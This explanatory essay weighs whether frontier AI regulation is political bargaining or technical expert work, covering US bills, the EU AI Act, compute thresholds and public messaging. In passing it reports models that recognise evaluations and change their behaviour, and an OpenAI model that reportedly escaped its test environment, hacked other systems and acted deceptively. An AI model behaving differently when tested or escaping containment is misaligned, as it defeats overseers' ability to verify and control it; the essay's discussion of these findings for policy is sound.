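# Should AI regulation be treated as a political project or a technical one?

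## What "political" and "technical" mean in arguments over AI rules

AI regulation is the set of laws, official standards and agency decisions that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which only a few companies can afford to train. People who want rules for these models disagree about what the rules should contain and how to get them adopted. One camp holds that every rule leaves some people better off and others worse off, so its supporters should acknowledge the losses, bargain with the groups who bear them and build a coalition in public. The other camp holds that AI rules need precise drafting and support from both parties, that public conflict ruins both, and that experts should therefore do the work quietly.

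The two camps often misunderstand each other because "political" has several meanings. In the broad sense, a decision is political when it involves a choice between the interests or values of different people, whether or not any political party has a view on it. The word can also refer to open bargaining, in which affected groups state their demands publicly and trade concessions. In everyday use it often means partisan, with one party backing a position and its rival opposing it. A person can think AI rules are political in the broad sense and still want to keep the parties from fighting over them.

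"Technical" is ambiguous too. It can describe a question that evidence could settle, or a procedure in which experts decide and elected politicians stay out. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a paper on how policymakers should react to AI systems, is about procedure. It contrasts policymaking as a systematic, technical decision process with policymaking through deliberation, and favours deliberation for AI because the choices are complex, ambiguous and contested. A procedure can be technical in this sense even when the question isn't, since experts sometimes decide things that no evidence could settle. Legislators also sometimes vote on questions that an experiment could answer.

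### A rule requiring tests before release

Suppose a law requires developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. By early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious proposals of roughly this kind, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before each release, and the FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards.

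Some of what such a rule needs is plainly technical. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, distinguishes three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the intended property. If a model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answer key online, its score partly reflects skill at web research. Ecological validity concerns whether the test conditions resemble real use, and inference validity concerns which conclusions the results can support. For example, good behaviour in a hundred staged scenarios may not show that a model will behave well outside them.

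Evidence supports that worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI auditing as developing but still immature, and reports that some frontier systems can now tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. It gives the example of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model mentioned so often that it was likely being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. *The Evaluation Differential* cites causal evidence from work by OpenAI and Apollo, in which covert behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and fell when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated.

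A legislature could therefore pass a testing rule and have no sound test to require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important duties in a blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. But not every gap comes from a lack of scientific knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the unsolved problems into those where scientists lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on the method but organisations fail to carry it out. More research helps most with the first kind.

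Even if the test worked perfectly, somebody would still have to decide who pays for it. Legislators usually begin with a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is a rough stand-in for ability, which is harder to measure. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds tests of company size. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verifier. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended this design because it reaches only a handful of companies and spares startups. It also means that a smaller firm could train a model above the compute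 threshold without having to hire a verifier.

Lawmakers also choose whom a rule protects. The same version of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A hiring system that turned away thousands of qualified applicants because of their race would fall outside the definition. There may be good reasons to leave that harm to other laws, but no one could find them by measuring the model.

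Someone must also decide how much risk to accept. Under the July bill, mitigation is adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Testers might estimate the chance of a disaster, but they can't determine from that estimate how much weight to give a new medicine for some people against a small chance of mass death for others. Ziosi and colleagues place this decision in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has analysed a particular risk.

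The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which cites this example, found no AI developer that had stated its own tolerance in such terms. Developers still set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose, but outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety thresholds in the United States have historically come from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. It also cites the risk theorist Starr, who considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts move from assessing risks to deciding on them. This view is hard to apply to aviation, where an agency set the threshold and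 few passengers consider it oppressive.

### Accepting one meaning and rejecting another

Writing in Meer, Alex Petropoulos states the broad claim bluntly: "AI regulation has always been and will always be political." Petropoulos argues that any proposal with trade-offs, whether between aims or between groups, will upset some people more than others. This is plainly right for the release test. Petropoulos then concludes that safety advocates should embrace politics and bargain. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a quiet agency can sometimes handle a choice with winners and losers better than a public campaign would.

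*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes the weighing of economic interests against those of society as "fundamentally *political*", and contrasts it with a technocratic process. But it opposes centralised government regulation of AI, partly because regulated firms tend to shape the rules in their own favour and regulators tend to defer to the firms' expertise.

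Bargaining over a release test has mostly been about preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Companies dislike facing many sets of state rules, so legislators can offer them a single national rule in return for new duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early version of this trade in June. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that paired the power to block models with an override of state laws. By December the terms had changed considerably, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would preempt stronger state laws.

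Some people want open bargaining over AI rules as a way to keep conflict under control. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted and interviewed in *The Political Economy of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2025), calls for deliberate coalition-building and policy planning. Without them, he expects chaos and conflict that would hurt everybody, from those most worried about risk to those who want to race ahead.

The SAFE AI Act shows how a rule can be political in the broad sense without being partisan. It would impose costs on companies, including civil penalties, and its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors gave rather different reasons for backing the same bill. Jacobs spoke of companies that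 write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy spoke of clear rules, an outside check on the companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Still, a single Republican sponsor is limited bipartisan support, and the bill was the only one of the three with any formal backing from both parties.

It is uncertain whether AI will stay out of party politics. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, AI debates do not divide neatly along party lines, and both US parties are split internally. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) found that the parties cooperated broadly in early state lawmaking on AI, from 2019 to 2022, but they also found signs of more disagreement since then.

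Depoliticisation is the practice of placing a decision with experts, agencies or fixed rules so that elected politicians no longer visibly make it. One aim is to keep the issue out of party conflict. Politicisation, its opposite, moves an issue from expert or administrative handling into open public conflict. In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, the political scientist Matt Wood distinguishes handing decisions to unelected bodies from two other processes, in which a topic fades from public debate or people come to treat it as fate that nobody controls. Each can happen without the others. Governments may handle fertility treatment at arm's length, for instance, while the public argues about it intensely. An expert agency could likewise run the release test while the evening news reports every decision it makes.

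### Who is arguing

AI safety advocates seek rules mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, so they naturally support a release test. AI ethics advocates focus on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses, which a test for bioweapons does little to address. The two groups can still want some of the same measures. Petropoulos points out that the greater transparency safety advocates want because of extreme risks also helps with more moderate and immediate ones.

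Accelerationists want faster AI development and see most new rules as harmful. According to Petropoulos, the most committed believe that technology is always beneficial on balance and that progress is a goal in itself. More moderate opponents of regulation think it slows growth too much. Many on this side also believe that releasing powerful models openly makes them safer, because more people can inspect them.

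AI companies are a separate group, although they often borrow the language of the other groups. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation on the ethics and accountability side, sharply criticises this in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which recalls that companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and describes their policy promises as fickle. Safety advocates have also been disappointed. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

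In Europe, the details of a rule may be set out in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives products following it a presumption of compliance with the law. A standards committee can therefore end up deciding what legislators left vague. In the United States, groups that disagree over AI rules can also fight through super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates.

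The main events run as follows:

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **December 2023:** European Union negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as US president, and federal policy turns towards faster AI development and fewer regulatory obstacles.
- **July 2025:** The Senate rejects a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, leaving the states free to legislate, as Grossmann notes in *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in*.
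- **2026:** Rival super PACs, which had raised tens of millions of dollars according to the Marketing AI Institute's *The Politicization of AI*, contest the midterm elections.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, a result whose meaning for the industry Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, examines.

Hardly anyone in this argument denies that a release test needs good science, or that somebody has to pay for it. The positions part on four other questions:

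1. Can technical rules avoid choices about values, or do they only make those choices harder to see?
2. Do advocates gain support by admitting the trade-offs in their proposals, or do they arm their opponents?
3. Do people who leave politics out come to excuse the costs of a rule as the price of a good end, and does open politics prevent this?
4. Does us-versus-them division come from ignoring political disagreement, or from bringing it into the open?

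## The case for doing AI regulation as open politics

Petropoulos wrote *When AI meets politics*, a Meer essay that calls AI regulation political by nature, soon after European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The essay responds to policymakers who warn against politicising AI rules. Petropoulos argues that trade-offs always upset some people more than others, so anyone who ignores the politics of a proposal also ignores its trade-offs and will excuse any downside as "a means to an end". If people don't admit that a proposal creates losers, they can't offer those losers a compromise. The losers then get nothing, and the two sides harden into "us vs them". Petropoulos concludes that safety advocates should find out who opposes them and why, and then bargain.

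The first AI rules met little resistance, which is odd if such rules are political by nature. Petropoulos attributes this to advocates picking "low-hanging fruit". Safety and ethics advocates could both support more transparency. Governments welcomed a chance to take back some control from the AI labs, and they presented their plans as good for innovation, which reassured the people who cared most about growth. By late 2023 the easy measures were running out. France and Germany thought they might catch up with the United States in AI, and they saw strict rules for large models as an obstacle.

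### The AI Act negotiations

EU laws usually take their final form in a trilogue, a negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member governments) and the Commission (which proposes the law). In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the Council when governments asked to exempt these models from regulation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2023) reported that France and Germany thought the rules would handicap local companies, and that each had a start-up to protect, Mistral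 AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

The final talks began on 6 December. They lasted 36 hours according to Petropoulos, and 37 according to Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the law, in the *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in a first session of 22 hours, then spent Friday from nine in the morning until shortly before midnight on banned uses and national security.

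Parliament largely won the argument over foundation models. Developers of the most powerful models would have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of rules, but got them only as a supplement to the rules. The governments did better on Friday, winning exceptions that let police, with prior authorisation, use live facial recognition in public for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a victim of crime.

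All this supports Petropoulos on the broad point, since the negotiators could not have determined by measurement how much surveillance to accept to catch more criminals. It gives weaker support to the advice about bargaining, because much of the negotiation concerned police powers, which no concession to AI start-ups would have settled, and because the side that conceded least on large models got most of what it wanted.

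The losing governments did reopen the dispute, however. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing the Commission to exempt more models from the strictest duties to ease the burden on local firms. A bargain in 2023 might have prevented this second dispute, but it might also have conceded at the start what the governments were still asking for two years later.

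### Weighing costs without a political fight

The weakest step in Petropoulos's argument is the claim that ignoring politics means ignoring trade-offs. Government economists routinely weigh trade-offs, mostly outside partisan disputes. Since 1981 successive US presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them.

Suppose a test that every new model must pass before release costs developers $300 million a year, and costs users another $200 million because new products reach them later. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. If the test lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, which is $500 million more than it costs. The test would break even if it lowered the chance by 1 in 20,000. If an analyst published these figures and invited objections, nobody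 could fairly accuse them of hiding the costs.

But the total doesn't show who pays. It would be $200 million whether the whole loss fell on patients waiting for a better diagnostic tool or a billion chatbot users lost twenty cents each. Economists usually apply the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a rule is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. The test also leaves out consent. The patients never agreed to wait, and before the rule, people who never use AI hadn't agreed to the risk its developers imposed on them.

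Economists can adjust for the first omission by giving more weight to some people's losses. In 2023 the Biden administration issued guidance that allowed agencies to count a dollar lost by a poor household more heavily than a dollar lost by a rich one, and in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it. Officials could not have chosen between the two policies by calculation, because the policies differed over how much a poor person's loss should count.

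The verdict in the example depends on whether the test lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000, and nobody can measure that. Two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and each would be tempted to present a guess as a finding.

An agency can count the losses from a rule without any public conflict, so Petropoulos goes too far in claiming that people who avoid politics must be blind to trade-offs. But counting the losses doesn't give the people who bear them a reason to accept them. They often do anyway, because the amounts are small or they never notice. Bargaining matters when the losers are organised enough to block the rule, as France and Germany nearly were.

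The British political theorist Bernard Crick made the general case for bargaining in *In Defence of Politics* (1962). He described politics as the way a community reconciles its different interests, by giving each a share of power that reflects how much the community depends on it. Better analysis couldn't replace this, because people would still want different things even if they agreed on the facts. The alternative is for one group to command the rest. Crick's formula is awkward for AI, however, because a country that depends heavily on a few AI developers would have to give them a large share of the power over AI rules.

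### What advocates could offer

Petropoulos thinks safety advocates must offer something to open-source developers, start-ups and the big AI labs, and suggests using compute thresholds, antitrust law and privacy law to do so.

A compute threshold works as a concession because whoever sets the number decides which companies have to comply. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover it only if Meta had used about 2.6 times as much computation.

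The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training computation of the largest public models, in a list that runs to mid-2025. Some of them fall between the two thresholds:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Covered at 10²⁵? | Covered at 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
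| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Yes | Probably |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Both Mistral models would face the stricter duties under the lower threshold but not under the higher one. The German company Aleph Alpha had no model on the list. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and only two exceeded 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). These counts are rough because developers often keep the figures private. An error of ten per cent would be enough to put Mistral Large below the lower threshold.

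Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). The duties for such models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

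California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Most of the duties apply only to developers that exceed both (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York has enacted the same two thresholds in its RAISE Act, which takes effect later. Congress has not passed a threshold.

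If a compute threshold stays fixed, a rule that its sponsors presented as covering a few giant companies will gradually cover many smaller ones too. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6 times a year. A developer whose largest run uses a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about eighteen months if it kept up with this trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ floating-point operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, although its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80.

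Petropoulos sees an advantage in this, because advocates could choose a number so high that it wouldn't apply to anyone for a few years, which would leave room for growth now and still protect people later. But this works only if the law lasts that long. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the threshold, Grok-3, came out the following month.

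Raising the EU threshold could be hard to tell apart from a technical correction, even if it were meant as a political concession. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the French and German governments want it higher to help their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has long warned about catastrophic risk, also supports a revision, because the technology has advanced. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. If the Commission does raise it, safety advocates will have trouble presenting this as a concession they made, since many of them think the old number is out of date.

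Antitrust relief would appeal to the big labs. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so labs that jointly promised to delay a dangerous model could face a lawsuit. Petropoulos considers an exemption good for safety in its own right, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for one that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Petropoulos's essay does not mention that an exemption could also hurt customers, because companies that meet lawfully to discuss delays may find it easier to agree on prices or shut out a newcomer. A narrow waiver that required an official to be present at the meetings would reduce that danger.

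On privacy, Petropoulos suggests letting companies keep users' data for longer and delete personal data from their models in batches, because they can't retrain a model every time someone asks for a deletion. Start-ups could get even looser rules. Users would give something up under these terms but have no part in deciding them.

### What concessions bought in California and New York

Two American states have tried something close to this approach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that several large AI companies opposed. He objected partly because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public a false sense of security. Petropoulos would count this limit as a concession, since it spared smaller developers, but Newsom used it as an argument against the whole bill.

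Its successor, SB 53, involved more concessions. To meet opponents' concerns, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. They also removed a power for the Attorney General to issue regulations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

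The concessions were larger in New York. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. IAPP reported that Governor Kathy Hochul made amendments a condition of signing it. These removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Companies must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, within 72 hours in most cases.

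Bargaining therefore produced two laws, where the earlier attempt had produced none. Both make companies disclose information they could previously keep private, but neither lets the state stop a release. An advocate of a release test with consequences could reasonably say that the bargain removed the main point of the bill. Petropoulos might reply that disclosure is a first step, and that the public gets less if the governor vetoes a stronger bill.

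### Building public pressure

Other advocates also accept that AI rules are political, but they think safety groups have little to bargain with until far more of the public supports them.

Some want to move money and staff from policy research into advocacy now. They argue that a company that releases a model early collects most of the profit but bears only part of any harm. Researchers understood this problem years ago and have already proposed remedies, such as outside audits and stricter liability. Another paper won't change what a company earns by going first, but a law could, and passing laws takes political effort. This argument is persuasive for measures like incident reporting, which need no new science, but less so for a release test, because sound testing methods are still missing and a campaign can't produce them.

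Quiet work inside government has had successes, but many of them didn't last. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 report from Transformer, lists Biden's executive order, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU AI Act among insiders' achievements, but adds that Trump rescinded the order and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Supporters of a public movement conclude that rules without public support have nobody to defend them. They may be right, but the executive order is a poor test because a new president can cancel even a popular one.

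Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay, argues that the movement should bring in people from outside the field. The movement is tiny. In March a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First tells Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with groups that have power of their own. The obvious candidates are workers who fear for their jobs, parents, and people who live near planned data centres.

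McCoy also argues that these groups belong together because the problems with jobs, surveillance and harm to children are "symptoms" of the same underlying problem, which is that a small set of investors and executives answer to nobody. If that is right, labour unions, AI ethics advocates and AI safety advocates don't have to agree on whether AI could cause human extinction, as long as they agree that a few companies shouldn't settle these matters alone.

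Groups that share an opponent may still want different things, however. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement could include many different groups because they all wanted to slow and reverse warming. Rogers was unsure whether the groups concerned about AI could agree on a shared goal. A writers' union, for example, could lose interest in tests for bioweapons once it won a contract limiting AI scripts. Leicht, who favours planned coalitions but opposes a popular movement, worries that other groups' demands would push catastrophic risk off the agenda.

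The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe's defence of open conflict suits this approach better than Crick's. She argues that every consensus leaves somebody out, so a democracy can't hope to end conflict between groups. But it can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to take part. When people have no legitimate way to express a disagreement through politics, she expects the disagreement to return in an uglier form.

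Transformer's essay suggests something similar about AI. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people online cheered. The essay argues that organised campaigns would give this anger a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might have expected. One comparison can't prove much, and the climate movement has had more time than the new AI groups to develop norms against violence.

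### Which messages move people

The threat that worries safety advocates most is a poor message for building a movement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the danger of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

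Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, which is enough for a fairly stable ranking.

Jobs ranked first. Children also did very well, and the three messages about them scored the most consistently of any theme. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

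The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, which would make AI matter more to voters and create demand for wider measures against risk. The survey didn't test whether that demand would follow. A voter who signs a petition about chatbots and children may have no view on whether the government should be able to block a new model. Jobs was the winning theme, but although people in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, they rarely connected the threat to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore do better than other messages in a survey without leading anyone to act politically. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had an interest in finding a message that works, but little to gain from finding that warnings about extinction don't.

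In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials as they listened to show approval or disapproval. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. The first script used warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to make catastrophe seem plausible, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious found that this script had a sizable effect on both conservatives and liberals, and many participants were horrified.

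The order of topics also mattered. The successful script began with jobs, children and privacy, then turned to the incident, and raised the possibility of catastrophe last. This fits the earlier survey better than it may seem, since the incident made an abstract danger concrete. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond the same way.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures, such as an emergency off switch, much more than the idea of "more regulation". If this holds for the wider public, a campaign for a release test may not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, reports similar support. Voters in its survey preferred mandatory to voluntary review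 of the most capable models before release by nearly three to one. But people often tell pollsters they support a policy and then vote on other issues, so a movement would have to get them to vote on AI regulation.

### The moratorium vote

The best evidence that organised pressure can work is the July 2025 defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In May, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' control over their likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal after an outcry, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

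The opponents formed an unusual alliance. State attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors wrote against the moratorium, and child-safety campaigners, musicians, unions and AI safety advocates joined them. Together they beat an industry with far more money. Few of them would have gone to a rally about superintelligence, and a campaign about extinction or one run only by experts could hardly have brought them together.

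The lopsided vote exaggerates the alliance's strength. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and other senators had little reason to keep supporting it. The alliance also consisted mainly of officials and established organisations, so its success is better evidence for recruiting groups that already have power than for mass protest.

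Critics reply that broad coalitions can block laws more easily than they can pass them. A governor who cared about states' rights and a singer who feared voice cloning could help defeat the same clause without agreeing on a replacement. To pass a law requiring a test before release, they would have to agree on who takes the test, who pays for it and what happens to a model that fails. The American system makes this even harder, because a bill can be stopped in committee, in either chamber or by the president. In early December 2026, Congress still had several rival bills before it and had passed no law on frontier models.

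The victory wasn't final, either. After losing in the Senate, opponents of state regulation turned to the executive branch. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted funding for states that enforce certain rules.

Still, blocking one law can make room for others. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and New York followed with its own law in December. The coalition didn't write either law, but the ban it blocked would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, making both largely pointless.

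### Where bargaining and pressure conflict

Petropoulos and the movement-builders both reject the idea that experts can settle AI rules quietly, but in practice they would often undermine each other. Petropoulos wants to offer the big labs something they value, while McCoy wants to unite people against their power. An antitrust waiver would let the largest companies cooperate more closely, which a campaign against concentrated power exists to oppose. Weaker privacy law would offend the AI ethics advocates whom a broad movement needs. A high compute threshold would do nothing for workers who lose out to a small, cheap model.

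They also need different things from their supporters. A negotiator must be able to promise that the campaign against a company will ease off if the company accepts the rule. The leader of a small, disciplined group can promise that, but nobody can promise it on behalf of unions, parents and protesters who joined for their own reasons and have their own grievances. Followers who have heard for months that a company endangers their children may well see any deal with it as a betrayal.

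On the other hand, concessions achieve little without some pressure. A company that expects no law has no reason to accept a mild one, and would be sensible to take the antitrust waiver and keep opposing the release test. New York's legislators could bargain with Governor Hochul because they had already passed a stronger bill that awaited her signature.

The two approaches may work best in sequence, with pressure first and concessions later. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that AI campaigners could take hope from the British movement to abolish slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass public support. That movement took two decades to end the slave trade and nearly three more to end slavery in most of the empire, which is far too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. It also ended in a bargain in 1833, when Parliament,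 to get abolition through, agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

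## The case for keeping AI regulation technical and out of public conflict

Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that AI rules create losers and that somebody has to bargain with them, but wants the bargaining done early, while few voters are paying attention. Leicht's April 2026 essay, *Seductive Salience*, makes the fullest case for this. Many advocates expect AI to become more salient, meaning that it will matter more when voters judge politicians, and they expect politicians to respond by doing what the public wants on AI. Leicht agrees that AI will become more salient but does not accept that politicians will respond that way.

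### Why attention can make policy worse

Leicht argues that voters will find it hard to see what AI is doing. Its benefits spread thinly through the economy, as slightly faster growth or a drug that reaches patients sooner. Hardly anyone will credit these to AI, and layoffs make a better news story. The worst dangers may give little warning. Many of AI's critics also think it is a scam, so they have little interest in rules for a technology that works. Voters could end up believing that AI matters a great deal but misunderstanding why.

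Politicians fit AI into the arguments they already make. A senator who has spent decades attacking corporate power will attack AI companies, and one who distrusts social media firms will treat AI as more of the same. Leicht thinks what happens to an AI bill will then depend on whether voters find the connection convincing and how angry they already are about the original issue. For example, if unemployment rose because of high interest rates, voters might blame AI and Congress might restrict it. If the economy then recovered, support for the restrictions could vanish just as the models became more dangerous.

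Some policies still do some good in rough form. Leicht thinks rules for frontier models don't, and that a rough version can do the opposite of what its supporters intended. Suppose that Congress, after a scandal, required a very strict test before any public release. A developer could keep its best model inside the company and use it to build the next one. Leicht told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the most frightening scenarios involve these internal models, which thieves might steal or developers might lose control of. A release test would come too late to prevent either. However, a law can also require tests before internal use, and campaigners could explain that to voters just as easily.

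The evidence that attention makes AI politics volatile is mixed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments that exposed people in several countries to competing political messages about AI, automation and the economy. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but also made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a movement, but they suggest that public argument about AI may be less volatile than Leicht fears.

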